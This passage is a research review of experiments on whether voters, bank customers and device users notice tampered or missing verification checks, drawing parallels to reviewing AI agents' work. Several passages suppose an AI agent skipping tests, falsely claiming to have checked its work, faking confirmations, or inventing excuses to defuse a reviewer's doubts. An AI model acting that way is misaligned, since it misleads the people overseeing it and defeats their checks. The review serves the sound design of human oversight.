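High detection rates for vote tampering depend on people making the comparison. In the 2019 experiment, Kulyk and colleagues told participants to verify their votes, and everyone using return codes noticed a wrong code. In the 2020 experiment, participants' main task was to cast a vote, and 5 of the 21 with the original sheet missed the wrong code. The two experiments also used different sheets, so the instruction to verify may explain only part of the difference.

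Marky, Zollinger and colleagues (2021) tested five ways of verifying a vote. Nissen and colleagues report that 84% of participants using tracking codes noticed an altered vote. Hilt, Mack and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Johnny Checks but Doesn’t Alert* that 64% of participants using a second device noticed one.

Participants in that experiment reported problems through the voting system itself. With the second device, for example, the verification screen asked whether the displayed vote was the one they intended, and the researchers counted a click on "No" as a report. This question prompts people to compare the two votes, and a real attacker might be able to remove it or discard the answer. The figures therefore measure how well people compare votes when prompted, which is a more favorable situation than most voters or reviewers would face under attack.

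People often struggle with a more complicated check even when nobody interferes. In *What Did I Really Vote For?*, Marky, Kulyk and colleagues (2018) tested three versions of the Benaloh challenge, in which a voter has the device open an encrypted vote and then discards that vote. The 95 participants were first-time voters, about 18 years old, and the researchers explicitly told them to verify.

In the manual version, participants wrote down a 43-character code, copied data to another website and compared the results. Only 19 of 31 completed the check. The completion rate was 26 of 32 both when the system transferred the data automatically and when participants scanned QR codes with a phone. Marky and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found lower rates for the manual version, 2 of 20 people in one and 43% in the other.

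Of the 24 people who did not complete the check, 15 later said they had verified successfully. They would have had a false sense of security, and anyone who surveyed them would have overestimated how much checking took place.

These failures weaken Benaloh's statistical argument but don't defeat it. In the earlier example of 300 altered ballots, the chance of exposure drops from about 95% to about 84% if only 61% of challenges succeed, as happened in the manual version. The attacker would do much better by removing the option to challenge.

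### What people say after they learn the answer

Nissen and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on whether people can say afterwards what they noticed. They recruited 306 people online and exposed 125 of them, in five groups of 25, to a manipulation. All participants received a letter with a link for reporting problems.

In two groups, the published list showed the participant's tracking code beside the wrong candidate. In two more, the code was missing from the list. For the remaining group, the researchers removed every mention of verification from the voting system, so participants never received a tracking code.

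The researchers measured detection in three ways. They counted reports through the link, asked participants in a survey about any problems, and then revealed the manipulation and asked whether they had noticed it.

| What the system did (25 people in each row) | Reported it through the link | Described a problem before the debriefing | Said after the debriefing that they had noticed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
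| Changed the vote, automatic code | 15 | 16 | 25 |
| Changed the vote, partly chosen code | 19 | 13 | 23 |
| Removed the vote from the list, automatic code | 13 | 16 | 21 |
| Removed the vote from the list, partly chosen code | 9 | 16 | 17 |
| Removed every mention of verification | 0 | 0 | 16 |

The reporting rate ranged from 76% to zero. In the last group, nobody reported a problem or described one in the survey, but after the researchers explained what was missing, 16 of the 25 said they had noticed.

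Some of the 16 may have been telling the truth. They could have wondered why there was no tracking code but not considered it a problem, or not thought it worth reporting in a study. Nissen and colleagues also suggest that people may not have wanted to admit that they missed the manipulation. Since none of the 16 had mentioned it when the survey asked about problems, their later answers are weak evidence that they noticed it and no evidence that they would have acted on it.

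In the second row, 19 people reported the changed vote but only 13 described a problem when answering the earlier survey question, so at least six people who had noticed the change did not mention it there. Reports through an independent channel are the best measure of whether officials would have found out, but they undercount how many people noticed, because some who notice don't report it.

This also applies to a company that wants to know whether its staff check an AI agent's work. If it asks them after an incident whether they noticed that the agent skipped the tests, more will probably say yes than actually noticed. It could learn more by occasionally planting a skipped test and counting how many staff report it.

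The comparison between the groups has weaknesses. The researchers recruited the group with no verification in December 2023 and the other manipulated groups in April, so assignment between that group and the others was not random. The April groups also saw a page from the researchers, outside the voting system, telling them that they could now verify their vote. Without that prompt, fewer might have looked at the list. Some voters might also notice the problem even though the result was 0 of 25. If the true rate were 11%, a group of 25 would still produce no reports about one time in 20.

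### A screen that claims to have done the check

In their 2026 study of complaints, Hilt and colleagues prevented participants from verifying their votes and falsely told them that the check had been done. Instead of showing a return code after participants voted, the website displayed the message "We have checked your verification code for you" and repeated the party they had chosen. An AI system that reports having tested its own work makes a similar claim, which may be true or false.

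Only 67 of the 150 participants detected the manipulation, even though they had several advantages. They received their voting material on paper by post and used an honest version of the same system about three weeks before the manipulated one. The posted letter said that it took precedence over anything on the screen, and the sheet warned them to complain immediately if no return code appeared. The researchers also told them to read everything carefully.

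Hilt and colleagues compared three versions of a voting procedure. The first was the Swiss procedure, in which voters enter a confirmation code and check a finalisation code. The second added a new way to complain. The third kept the new complaint method but dropped the confirmation and finalisation steps.

| Version | Detected the manipulation | Average time to vote with the honest system |
| --- | --- | --- |
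| Swiss procedure | 18 of 50 (36%) | 108 seconds |
| Swiss procedure with new complaint method | 23 of 52 (44%) | 104 seconds |
| New complaint method, no extra confirmation steps | 26 of 48 (54%) | 38 seconds |

The shortest version had the highest detection rate, but the differences between versions are not statistically significant ($p = 0.19$). The extra steps, meant to encourage voters to check the return code, took more than a minute and did not raise detection.

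Hilt and colleagues plausibly suggest that extra steps might do harm because a voter who still expects more codes may assume that the missing one will appear later. One participant noticed that the return code was missing but said that the box for the confirmation code was a distraction. A missing return code is harder to dismiss if it is the last thing a voter expects to see.

A voter who sees a wrong return code can withhold the confirmation code, so that the false vote doesn't count, and then vote on paper if that option exists. Removing the confirmation step would end this protection, but voters would no longer lose their votes by forgetting to confirm.

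### Getting a complaint past the device

A voter who notices a problem still has to tell someone who can act on it. In the 2020 experiment by Kulyk and colleagues, the altered website had a support button that displayed a false phone number. Several participants who noticed the wrong code said they would call that number instead of the one on their sheet, which would have connected them to the attacker. Others said they would log in again and retry. An attacker could leave the second vote alone to make the voter think the problem had gone away.

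Real elections offer little protection against this. Hilt and colleagues found that the Swiss canton of St. Gallen asks voters to call or send an email, while voters in Germany's social insurance elections got only a general email address. A compromised device could block the email and display a fake reply.

Their solution is a pair of complaint codes on the posted sheet. The voter uses a different device to open a separate complaint website and enters the first code. If the complaint reaches the authorities, their servers send back the second code, which the voter compares with the sheet. An attacker who intercepts the complaint doesn't know the second code, so they can't convincingly confirm receipt.

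To test this, Hilt and colleagues put a false complaint button on the manipulated voting page. Anyone who used it, or who opened the complaint website on the device they had voted with, reached the simulated attacker's copy of that website. The copy displayed a thank-you message and a notice that a review had found no issues, but no second code.

| | Without complaint codes | With complaint codes |
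| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 50 | 100 |
| Detected the manipulation | 18 | 49 |
| Tried to complain | 16 | 48 |
| Complained to the attacker first | 10 | 30 |
| Then switched device and complained again | 0 | 17 |
| Complaints that reached the authorities | 6 | 35 |
| Share of all participants | 12% | 35% |

The difference between 12% and 35% is unlikely to be due to chance ($p < 0.01$ in a chi-square test on these counts). Most of it comes from what people did after they noticed, and a small part comes from the higher detection rate in the groups with complaint codes, which may itself be due to chance.

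All the sheets told voters to complain from a different device. In both columns, 62.5% of those who complained used the wrong route first, so the complaint codes did not make people more likely to follow this instruction. The codes helped because 17 of the 30 people whose complaints had gone to the attacker noticed that no second code appeared and tried again. People seem to be much better at noticing a missing code when they already suspect a problem and have just read what to expect.

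Of the 48 people who tried to complain, 35 succeeded, which is the 73% used for $r$ in the earlier table. The other 13 believed the attacker or gave up. In the version that still required a confirmation code, all six people whose complaints failed went back and entered the code, which would have made the false vote count. All 10 people who complained to the attacker without complaint codes did the same.

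A user who questions an AI agent's work in the agent's own chat window is in much the same position as a voter who uses the false button. The user would need a receipt that the agent could not produce, such as a ticket number in a confirmation that a separate system sends directly to the user.

### Warning people in advance

Merino, Azhir and colleagues (2024), in *E-Vote Your Conscience*, tested whether a warning helps people notice when steps are in the wrong order. They recruited 150 people in a park near Boston to register for online voting at a kiosk, which issued each person a real voting credential. Most participants could also make fake credentials, which look the same but cast votes that don't count. They could give these to anyone who tried to buy or control their vote.

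To create a real credential, the kiosk has to print a QR code and a symbol before the voter chooses and scans an envelope. If the voter scans the envelope first, the credential is fake. A compromised kiosk reversed these two steps, so voters left with only a fake credential that they believed was real. Karlof and colleagues had described the same kind of attack on voting machines 19 years earlier.

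Before using the compromised kiosk, 30 people watched a video that explained how to make real and fake credentials. Three of them (10%) told the staff member that something was wrong. Another 30 watched a video that was 35 seconds longer and showed, under the word "BEWARE", how to recognize a hacked kiosk. Fourteen of them (47%) told the staff member. In a final survey, 6 people in the group without the warning and 17 in the group with it reported the problem.

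That is a large effect for a short warning, and the difference is statistically significant. But participants saw the warning minutes before the attack, and it prepared them for that kind of cheating. Merino and colleagues did not test whether people would remember the warning months later or recognize a different trick. More than half of those who saw the warning still told nobody at the time.

Even the correct order was hard to remember. Honest kiosks quizzed participants on it soon after they watched a video, and only 65 of the 90 people who took the quiz answered correctly on their first attempt. The compromised kiosk left out the quiz.

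No one who used an honest kiosk complained to staff about it, but about 8% said in the survey that they had noticed something odd, mostly because the process confused them.

Written guidance can help too. Hilt and colleagues recruited 437 people for *Why Johnny Checks but Doesn't Alert* and recreated the website and letters from a German computer science association's 2024 election. They compared these with an improved system, with and without a step-by-step guide. The guide told voters that its instructions overrode anything online and explained what to do if something was wrong. It significantly improved detection of verification prevention, in which the website claimed it had already checked the vote, and increased reporting of both kinds of manipulation.

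Another way to make the check harder to skip is to build it into voting itself. In *Increasing security without decreasing usability*, Volkamer, Kulyk and colleagues (2022) added code voting to existing systems. In code voting, a voter submits a code that stands for a candidate, which keeps the choice secret from the device. Participants scanned QR codes instead of typing, and the researchers found that detection of manipulation improved significantly without a significant loss of usability. However, according to Nissen and colleagues, only a minority noticed when the website removed the verification steps.

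Hilt and colleagues warn that scanning codes from the sheet with a compromised device may also reveal the return codes to it. The device could then display the code the voter expects even if the vote was false, and the sheet would no longer be an independent reference. A reviewer could make the same mistake by uploading the answers for a planned spot check to the agent's workspace.

### How far the results apply outside the laboratory

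All of these were mock elections, and most participants voted for a party the researchers had chosen. Real voters care more about their vote and might look more closely. But the researchers paid most of the participants, often told them to read the instructions, and in some studies watched them vote. In Estonia, where checking is optional, only about 5% of online voters check. The detection rates for vote tampering are therefore best read as rates among people who check, and the rate among all voters would be much lower.

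In the experiments, most people missed the manipulation even after using an honest version in one or two elections two or three weeks earlier. More experience might help people notice a missing step, and voters in Switzerland and Estonia may use the same system for years.

The percentages are uncertain because the groups were small. With the improved sheet, 9 of 21 people noticed a missing code, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to almost two thirds. Many of the studies also share authors and materials, so they are not fully independent replications. Even so, in the studies that tested both manipulations, people were much worse at noticing a missing check than a changed vote, whether the check used return codes, tracking codes or a second device.

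The simulated attackers were also fairly crude, displaying a fixed message and unable to respond to doubts. In *Why Johnny Checks but Doesn’t Alert*, Hilt and colleagues point out that an attacker could claim an update had made the printed instructions invalid, and that nobody knows whether voters would still trust them. An AI system could make up such an explanation on the spot and adapt it to whatever the user had just questioned.

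## Voting experiments on who reads a printed ballot

In most of the online experiments, voters did worst when the device removed the check from the screen. A ballot-marking device can't do that as easily, because it prints the vote in plain words on paper. The voter makes choices on a touchscreen, reviews them on screen, presses "print", and carries the sheet to a scanner that counts it. A hacked device can print the wrong name, but it can't alter the sheet afterwards or stop the voter from reading it. Voters still need a reason to read the sheet, and whether they have one may depend on who reminds them and when.

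### Why an audit cannot find a misprinted vote

Paper ballots protect well against a scanner that miscounts. Appel, DeMillo and Stark describe the standard safeguard, a risk-limiting audit, in *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters* (2020). Officials draw ballots at random and read them by hand until the sample gives strong evidence that the reported winner really won, or until they have read every ballot. If the reported result is correct, confirming a 1% margin takes about 700 ballots. If it is wrong because of a counting error, the audit has at least a 95% chance of correcting it.

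But the audit, like a recount, can't catch a ballot-marking device that misprints votes. If a voter selects Alice and the device prints Bob, the scanner and the auditor will both read Bob. No one can confirm the voter's choice from the touchscreen, because it has usually cleared by the time the sheet comes out, and a hacked device could change the display to match the paper.

### Signs, spoken prompts and lists

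Bernhard and colleagues measured how often voters catch such an error. In 2019 they set up mock polling places in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and told 241 participants that the study was about the usability of a new voting machine. Participants voted in 13 contests from the city's 2018 election. The researchers had reprogrammed real touchscreen voting machines so that the review screen showed each participant's choices correctly, but every printed ballot had one contest wrong. An observer noted who looked at the printed ballot for at least two seconds.

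| What the voter received | Looked at the ballot | Told a poll worker | Reports as a share of those who looked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 36 of 91 (40%) | 6 (6.6%) | 17% |
| A sign above the scanner | 4 of 30 (13%) | 2 (7%) | 50% |
| A spoken instruction at check-in | 14 of 30 (47%) | 2 (7%) | 14% |
| A spoken reminder at the scanner | 23 of 25 (92%) | 4 (16%) | 17% |
| A spoken question at the scanner | 12 of 31 (39%) | 4 (13%) | 33% |
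| A list of candidates and the reminder | 13 of 13 (100%) | 5 (38%) | 38% |
| A list of candidates and the question | 20 of 21 (95%) | 18 (86%) | 90% |

(The counts are recalculated from the published percentages. The last column assumes that everyone who reported the error was among those the observer saw looking.)

Of the 30 people who passed the sign about checking their ballots, 11 never noticed it. Neither the sign nor the instruction at check-in, before people voted, raised reporting. More people reported the error when poll workers spoke to them after they had the printed ballot. Across the two wordings without a list, 8 of 56 people (14%) reported it, about twice the rate without any prompt, but these groups are small enough that the difference could be due to chance.

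A reminder that the paper ballot is the official record of the vote got nearly all participants to look at it, but only 4 of the 23 who looked reported anything. When asked whether they had carefully reviewed each selection on the printed ballot, one participant answered, "I checked it on the screen, it better be right."

The largest effect came from giving people a list of candidates to vote for, which they could hold beside the printout. Only the list combined with the question raised reporting by a statistically significant amount. The list had a smaller effect when poll workers used the reminder instead, and that difference is also unlikely to be due to chance ($p$ is about 0.008 in Fisher's exact test on these counts). The wording may therefore matter, although without a list the two wordings worked about equally well.

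Eight of the 34 people with a list did not vote as it directed. Only one of the eight noticed the error, compared with 73% of those who followed the list. A list helps less if the voter ignores it, and people who follow one instruction may also be more willing to follow the next. The names on the list were also random, so participants may have checked more carefully than they would have checked their own choices. Bernhard and colleagues tentatively recommend that voters bring lists they have made themselves, but the experiment did not test such lists.

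People who noticed the error spent an average of 121 seconds between printing and scanning their ballots, compared with 43 seconds for those who didn't. In the exit survey, 44 people described a change, and five of them thought they might have caused it by making a mistake.

None of the poll workers' sentences mentioned that the machine might print the wrong vote. Merino and colleagues compare these results with those from their registration kiosk, where a warning about hacked kiosks greatly increased reporting. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but telling people what fault to look for may work better than telling them to be careful.

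Spoken prompts are easy enough to use across a whole state. In early 2020, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that a pending Georgia rule would require poll workers to tell voters to review their ballots before scanning them, and that polling places would post signs. Based on the Ann Arbor figures, these measures would probably help a little, but most misprinted votes would still be scanned uncorrected.

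### Whether people can find errors and whether they do

Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020), in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, objected to judging voters by one overall detection rate, because a voter has to decide to examine the ballot and then find the error, and these steps can fail for different reasons. In their mock election in Houston, all 108 participants voted from a list, which they kept throughout. The ballot-marking device changed their votes in either one contest or 40% of the contests.

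Only 25 people (23%) examined the printed ballot, but 19 of those 25 (76%) noticed at least one change. In the earlier notation, $v$ is 0.23 and $d$ is 0.76, so the overall detection rate is $vd$, or 17.6%. (It is a coincidence that $d$ matches the rate for wrong return codes.)

People were much more likely to examine their printed ballots when reminded to. Half the participants got reminders on the screen at the start and end of voting, and the experimenter also reminded them aloud before they voted and after the ballot printed. Of this group, 44% examined the ballot, compared with 2% of those who got no reminders. These participants got all the reminders, so the experiment can't separate their effects. People also examined short ballots more often than long ones. A third of those whose ballots had five contests examined them, compared with 14% of those whose ballots had 40.

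The 76% comes from only 25 people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 91%. Those 25 had also chosen to look and may have been more careful than the others, who might not have done as well if made to check.

Kortum, Byrne and colleagues (2022), in *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, required all 64 participants to check the printed ballot. They told participants before voting that their job was to find any differences between the printed ballot and how they had voted, and afterwards asked them to circle the errors. Participants again had a list in hand. Across 1,440 contests they made four mistakes, missing three changes and circling one contest that was correct.

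Most of those contests were unaltered, so overall accuracy can overstate how well people detect alterations. If the researchers divided participants evenly among the conditions, the ballots contained 224 altered contests and people found 221 of them, or about 99%. Participants took an average of 57 seconds to check five contests and 226 seconds to check 40.

Kortum and colleagues conclude that voters can detect errors but mostly don't try. Appel and colleagues had argued that voters "cognitively cannot" do the task well, partly because people remember their own choices poorly. They cite a study in which half the voters who had examined their hand-marked ballots could not recall key features of them moments later. The 2022 experiment doesn't test this claim, because voters with a list don't need to remember their choices. It does show that ordinary people can check a printed ballot when they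 have a list, are told to check, and have enough time.

The 2022 paper goes too far when it attributes the low detection rates in earlier research to how researchers analyzed the data. In Ann Arbor, at most 17% of the people who looked at their ballots without any intervention reported the error. The reminder at the scanner more than doubled the share who looked, but did not change that 17%. Bernhard and colleagues counted a two-second glance as looking, which is far too little time to compare 13 contests. People therefore have to compare each item with something as well as look at the ballot, and the experiments with the highest detection rates among those who looked gave them a list to compare it with.

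Election security depends more on what voters do without an experimenter's instruction than on what they are able to do. Appel and colleagues cite observations from a real polling place in Tennessee, where half the voters did not look at the printout at all.

### Reminders from the device itself

Even a device that does not alter votes can direct people to the wrong check. In *How Voters Review and Verify Ballots*, Chapman, Baumeister and Quesenbery (2024) watched 35 people vote on three real ballot-marking devices, none of which altered any votes. The devices prompted people to check the review screen, often with phrases such as "last chance" or "final". One displayed a warning that voters could make no more changes after printing, but a voter who finds an error on the paper can ask for a new ballot.

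Sixteen people made a mistake of their own on a device. Five corrected it while voting and six from the review screen, but nobody corrected one after reading the printed ballot. Fewer than half the participants understood that their vote was cast when the paper went into the ballot box. Some thought the sheet was a receipt. Others said they expected a printer to print what was on the screen.

*Ensuring that voters verify their ballot needs a holistic approach*, from the Center for Civic Design, where the three researchers work, proposes better reminders on the screen, at the top of the printed ballot and on a sign at the scanner. These would help with devices that aren't malicious. But a malicious device controls the first two, and a sign at the scanner had no measurable effect in Ann Arbor.

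### Instructions on the back of the paper

Budurushi, Woide and Volkamer, in *Introducing Precautionary Behavior by Temporal Diversion of Voter Attention*, found a way to give the instruction at the right moment without relying on the voting machine. They ruled out instructions that the machine displays or prints, because a malicious machine could change them.

Their solution was to print the instructions on the back of the blank ballot paper, which poll workers load into the printer before the election. When the ballot comes out, the voter first sees two pictures and short instructions to verify all the selections and then fold the sheet. The voter has to turn it over to see the vote. The machine controls what it prints on the front, but not the instructions on the back, as long as the poll workers are honest and load the right paper.

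The researchers disguised the test as a memory experiment. Sixty-five people read a short text about Alan Turing, answered 15 multiple-choice questions on a computer, and handed in a printout of their answers. The possible answers for Turing's year of birth were 1910, 1911 and 1912, but every printout showed 1845. One group found the instructions on the back of the printout, while the other had read the same instructions in the guidelines at the start.

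| | Instructions on the printout (39 people) | Instructions at the start (26 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported the wrong answer | 77% | 19% |
| Folded the sheet as instructed | 90% | 27% |

Both groups received the sheet with the answers face down, so having to turn it over does not explain the difference. All 30 people who missed the error said afterward that they had verified their answers.

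The error was easy to notice because 1845 was not among the choices. A later experiment tested the same idea with less obvious changes. In *An Investigation into the Usability of Electronic Voting Systems for Complex Elections*, Budurushi, Renaud and colleagues asked 44 people to vote in a mock local election in Hesse, Germany, where a voter has up to 71 votes to distribute and can cross out candidates. The machine might replace a chosen party or candidate with another, or swap the numbers of votes between two candidates. Of the 22 people whose ballots had instructions on the back, 18 (82%) detected the change, compared with 8 of the 22 (36%) whose ballots had a blank back.

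These participants chose their own candidates and had no list from the researchers, so poor memory does not make checking hopeless. However, many may have had little to remember, because voters in Hesse can simply select one party. The only reason participants gave for not checking was trust in the system, and only one person who gave that reason found the change.

In another experiment in the same paper, people acting as election officials worked in pairs to compare 89 printed ballots with a scanner's record of them. Six ballots did not match, and none of the first four pairs, who compared in silence, found all six. The researchers then told 20 more pairs to read the selections aloud, and detection improved significantly. They changed the method partway through instead of assigning pairs at random, but reading aloud plausibly makes people compare the selections rather than glance at them.

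Neither experiment on the pre-printed instructions tested whether people would still follow them if the machine claimed they were out of date.

### What applies to AI output

None of these experiments involved AI systems, but some of what worked should help people who review an AI agent's output. A company could have the harness hold each finished change until a reviewer has checked it, and show the reviewer a prompt that the company wrote and the agent can't edit. The prompt would resemble the instructions on the back of the ballot. General advice in a training course is closer to the instruction at check-in, which had no measurable effect.

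Before giving the agent the refund task, the shop's reviewer could also list what three customers, including the one with the coat, should receive. Comparing the function's results with that list would take a minute and expose the error.

But a voter's list can cover the whole ballot, whereas the reviewer's list covers only the cases the reviewer thought of. The reviewer can also be wrong about the right answer, unlike a voter who knows she wants Alice. A reviewer who believed that the 30 days started at purchase would write down a refund of zero, and the faulty function would pass.

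Length is also a problem. People in the 2022 experiment needed almost six seconds per contest on the long ballot to match one name with another. At the same rate per line, checking the roughly 9,000 lines of code that Lopopolo's agents produced each working day would take about 14 hours. Judging a line of code is also harder than matching a name.

Voters also see these prompts only during elections, while a reviewer may see dozens in a day. Kortum and colleagues cite research suggesting that people heed warnings less as the warnings become more frequent. The voting experiments gave each person a prompt for at most two ballots, so they can't show how well it would work the hundredth time.

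## Experiments on comparing codes and messages across two devices

Return code sheets and pre-printed ballots gave voters something on paper to rely on, but many everyday security checks use a second device. For example, a person compares numbers on two phones, or reads a bank's text message before approving a payment on a computer. Experiments with these checks show how often people catch a mismatch and what they do when a website displays an excuse for a missing check.

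### How a short code exposes an interceptor

Suppose a customer's phone and a shop's till need to exchange encrypted messages by radio. Each sends the other a public key, which lets the other device encrypt messages that only the key's owner can read. An interceptor could replace both keys with its own, then read and alter every message between the devices.

To expose this, each device calculates and displays a short code from the keys it sent and received. If nobody interfered, both devices used the same keys and the codes match. If someone swapped the keys, the codes will almost always differ, which the customer can see.

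People can comfortably compare only short codes, and short codes are easy to attack. A six-digit code has only a million possible values, so an interceptor could keep generating false keys until it found some that gave both devices the same code. At 100,000 tries a second, this would take about ten seconds on average.

The devices prevent such a search by committing to their values first. Kainda (2011), in *Usability and Security of Human-Interactive Security Protocols*, describes a protocol by Nguyen and Roscoe. For two devices, it works roughly like this:

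1. Each device picks a secret random number. It sends its public key and a hash of the number, which is a scrambled version that nobody can work backwards from.
2. Once each device has the other's key and hash, it reveals its random number. The other device checks that number against the hash.
3. Each device calculates the code from both keys and both random numbers, and displays it.
4. The customer compares the two codes.

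The interceptor has to send each device a false key and a hash before that device reveals its random number, so it can't tell whether its choices will produce matching codes. If it changes them later, the check in step 2 will fail. In the Benaloh challenge, a voting device must likewise print the encrypted vote before asking the voter whether to cast it.

The interceptor gets only one guess. If the code has $k$ bits, the chance of a false match is one in $2^k$. A six-digit code has about 20 bits, so that chance is about one in a million. Someone who attacked 1,000 pairings would have about a 0.1% chance of getting even one match, and would cause about 1,000 mismatches that people could notice.

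Human error is a much bigger risk. If a share $m$ of people accept codes that differ, an attack succeeds with probability

$$2^{-k} + (1 - 2^{-k})m.$$

With a 20-bit code and $m = 5\%$, that is 5.0001%. Doubling the length to 40 bits would still leave it at 5%.

The check also assumes that neither device is compromised, because a compromised device can display any code. This limits its use with AI systems, since the agent is usually at one end of the conversation and not in the middle. Matching codes could confirm that the refund function the reviewer tested is the one running on the shop's website, but the customer with the coat would still get no refund from it.

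### How well people compare codes

Kainda asked 30 people to connect two phones before making a mock payment. Each did 33 tests, covering 14 ways of comparing or transferring a code. In some tests the codes matched, while in others they differed completely or by one character or word. The question on the phones was whether the codes were different, a wording that Uzun, Karvonen and Asokan (2007) had recommended in *Usability Analysis of Secure Pairing Methods*.

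| Task | Accepted codes that differed | Rejected or missed codes that matched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare six digits | 0 of 60 | 1 of 30 |
| Compare six letters and digits | 4 of 60 | 5 of 30 |
| Compare four words | 1 of 60 | 5 of 30 |
| Compare sentences | 0 of 60 | 5 of 30 |
| Compare pictures | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Compare melodies | 2 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Pick the matching digits from four options | 3 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
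| Pick the matching letters and digits from four options | 4 of 60 | 9 of 60 |

(The counts are recalculated from the published percentages. In the last two rows, "accepted" includes every wrong choice when no option matched, which Kainda treated as the worst case.)

Participants made few dangerous mistakes, but they knew their task was to compare codes. The samples are also too small to rank the methods reliably. Even if a method produced no errors in 60 tests, its true error rate could be several percent.

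Designers sometimes suggest replacing digits with something meaningful, but these results only partly support that idea. Neither sentences nor digits produced dangerous errors, but people took an average of 11 seconds to compare sentences and 6 to compare digits. Four words carried about 40 bits, compared with about 20 for six digits, so words can hold more information without becoming much harder to compare. Pictures also did well, although people sometimes spent a long time searching identical pictures for a difference.

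Having people select the matching code did not help either. Selecting should make them look at the options, but a person who expects a match may pick whichever looks closest.

### Making a skipped comparison fail

When users only have to confirm that two codes match, a person in a hurry can say yes without looking. One participant worried that people might "only compare the first few digits and think that the rest are matching". Kainda therefore recommended copying, in which the person types the code from one phone into the other, and the second phone compares the codes. Someone who doesn't read the code can't connect the phones, except by a lucky guess.

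Participants rated copying a six-digit code by typing it as slightly less usable than comparing it, and typing a code of letters and digits as much less usable. Three quarters of the failures with the six-digit code happened because people confused it with the four-digit PIN for the payment.

In *Secure and Usable Out-Of-Band Channels for Ad Hoc Mobile Device Interactions*, Kainda, Flechais and Roscoe (2010) tried to keep this protection with less typing. In their first method, one phone displays three numbered words. The other displays one of the words and prompts the person for its number, then does the same with a second word. In their second method, a phone displays its real code and a random decoy in an unpredictable order, and the person has to say which one matches the code on the other phone. The connection fails if the person presses "match" every time.

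In a test with 28 people, the methods took an average of 12.7 and 13.4 seconds. Between 4% and 7% of attempts failed in ways that did not endanger security. Kainda and colleagues compare these times with earlier work by Uzun and colleagues, in which copying took 13 seconds and comparing took 16.4 seconds. The extra protection therefore did not seem to add much time.

They call both methods resistant to security failures, but they did not simulate an attack. A careless person could still get through by guessing. With the decoy, someone who knows that exactly one code should match has a 50% chance of guessing the expected answers. With the words, there are six ways to choose two different numbers from three, so a random guess would succeed about one time in six. These chances are far lower than with a button that always works, but far higher than one in a million.

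This suggests that when a company adds a confirmation step for people who review an agent's work, it should check whether reviewers can pass the step without looking at the work and, if they can, how often a guess would succeed. Typing the refund for a specific order is a stronger check than ticking a box marked "I have reviewed the tests", as long as the reviewer can't copy the amount from the agent's summary.

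### Longer codes and messaging apps

Kainda's tests with nearly identical codes were harsher than most real attacks on short codes. Only 54 other six-digit codes differ from a given one in exactly one digit, so when the devices commit first, an interceptor would get one of those by chance about once in 18,500 attempts.

Key fingerprints are much longer codes that identify one person's public key, and people often compare them without any commitment step. An attacker usually can't find a false key with exactly the same fingerprint, but can search for one whose fingerprint looks similar, for instance with the same characters at the beginning and end.

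*An Empirical Study of Textual Key-Fingerprint Representations* (Dechand, Schürmann and colleagues, 2016) tested six text formats on 1,047 people. Participants detected attacks most often with sentences, and they did better with plain digits than with hexadecimal, the mixture of digits and letters that many programs use. This is stronger evidence for meaningful text than Kainda's small experiment.

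The format can make a large difference. In *Can Unicorns Help Users Compare Crypto Key Fingerprints?* (2017), Tan, Bauer and colleagues tested eight formats, including pictures, on 661 people. The simulated attack succeeded 6% of the time with the best setup and 72% with the worst. Selecting a fingerprint from a list again performed poorly, and some kinds of pictures protected people much better than others.

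Users of secure messaging apps first have to discover that there are keys to compare. *When SIGNAL Hits the Fan* (Schröder, Huber and colleagues, 2016) reported that most of the 28 participants in a test of the app Signal failed to compare keys correctly.

Explaining why a check matters can make people much more likely to complete it. *Is that you, Alice?* (Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues, 2017) studied 36 pairs of people using WhatsApp, Viber and Facebook Messenger. In the first phase, participants were told about possible threats, and 14% found and completed the comparison. In the second phase, they were also told why the comparison mattered, and 79% completed it. These figures count completed comparisons, so they don't show how many people would have caught an interceptor. But they suggest that a general warning is much less useful than pointing people to a particular check, as in the experiment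 with hacked registration kiosks.

### A text message with the wrong account number

People pairing two devices compare two codes that mean nothing to them. But when a bank texts customers to confirm a payment, they can compare the message with the payment they meant to make, as voters can compare a printed ballot with the choices they meant to make.

Suppose a customer enters a payment on a computer, and malicious software changes the account number before it reaches the bank. The bank texts the customer the payment details it received and a one-time code. The computer can't alter the text message, so the customer can discover the change by comparing the account number in the message with the one on the bill. The customer approves the payment by typing the code into the bank's website.

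AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues tested this with a simulated bank in *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization in Online Bank Security Systems*. According to iTnews' *Web banking risk down to human error*, attacks succeeded in 21% of cases when at least five digits of the account number differed, and in 61% when only one did.

The first figure is probably closer to the real risk, because a thief must control the receiving account and can rarely get one whose number differs from the intended one by a single digit. The study also took 79% as the share of users who would avoid a realistic attack. Still, a bank that relied on this check could lose about one in five of the payments that such software altered.

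Customers had to copy the one-time code from the message, which proves that they opened it but not that they read the account number. A better design might have the customer type part of the account number from the bill into the phone, which would release the code only if the digits matched. The phone would then detect an altered number even if the customer did not notice it.

An approval prompt can have the same weakness, even if the harness generates it and includes the agent's actual command. If the person only has to press "approve", they may not read the information that would expose a harmful command.

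### A website that excused its missing picture

In the bank experiment, the second device showed people evidence of an attack, whereas an earlier check on bank websites required users to notice that something was missing.

In the 2000s, several US banks asked customers to choose a personal picture. After a customer entered a username, the bank displayed the picture above the password box on the next page. Banks repeatedly told customers not to enter the password unless they saw their picture, since the people running a fake website wouldn't know which one to display.

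Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, tested this on 67 customers of one such bank, almost all of them students. Twenty-eight used their own accounts. The others played a doctor with a test account, and 20 of them also read that the doctor wanted to keep the password safe. Each person completed five banking tasks alone in a classroom while software on the laptop altered the pages.

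In the third task, the researchers removed the lock icon and the other sign of an encrypted connection. All 63 people whose actions they could confirm still entered their passwords. In the fourth task, they replaced the personal picture with a "Maintanance Notice" [sic] that the bank was upgrading its "award winning" picture feature, with a request to contact customer service if the picture did not reappear within 24 hours. In the fifth task, they showed a full-page browser warning that advised against continuing.

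| Group | Entered password after the maintenance notice | Entered password after the browser warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
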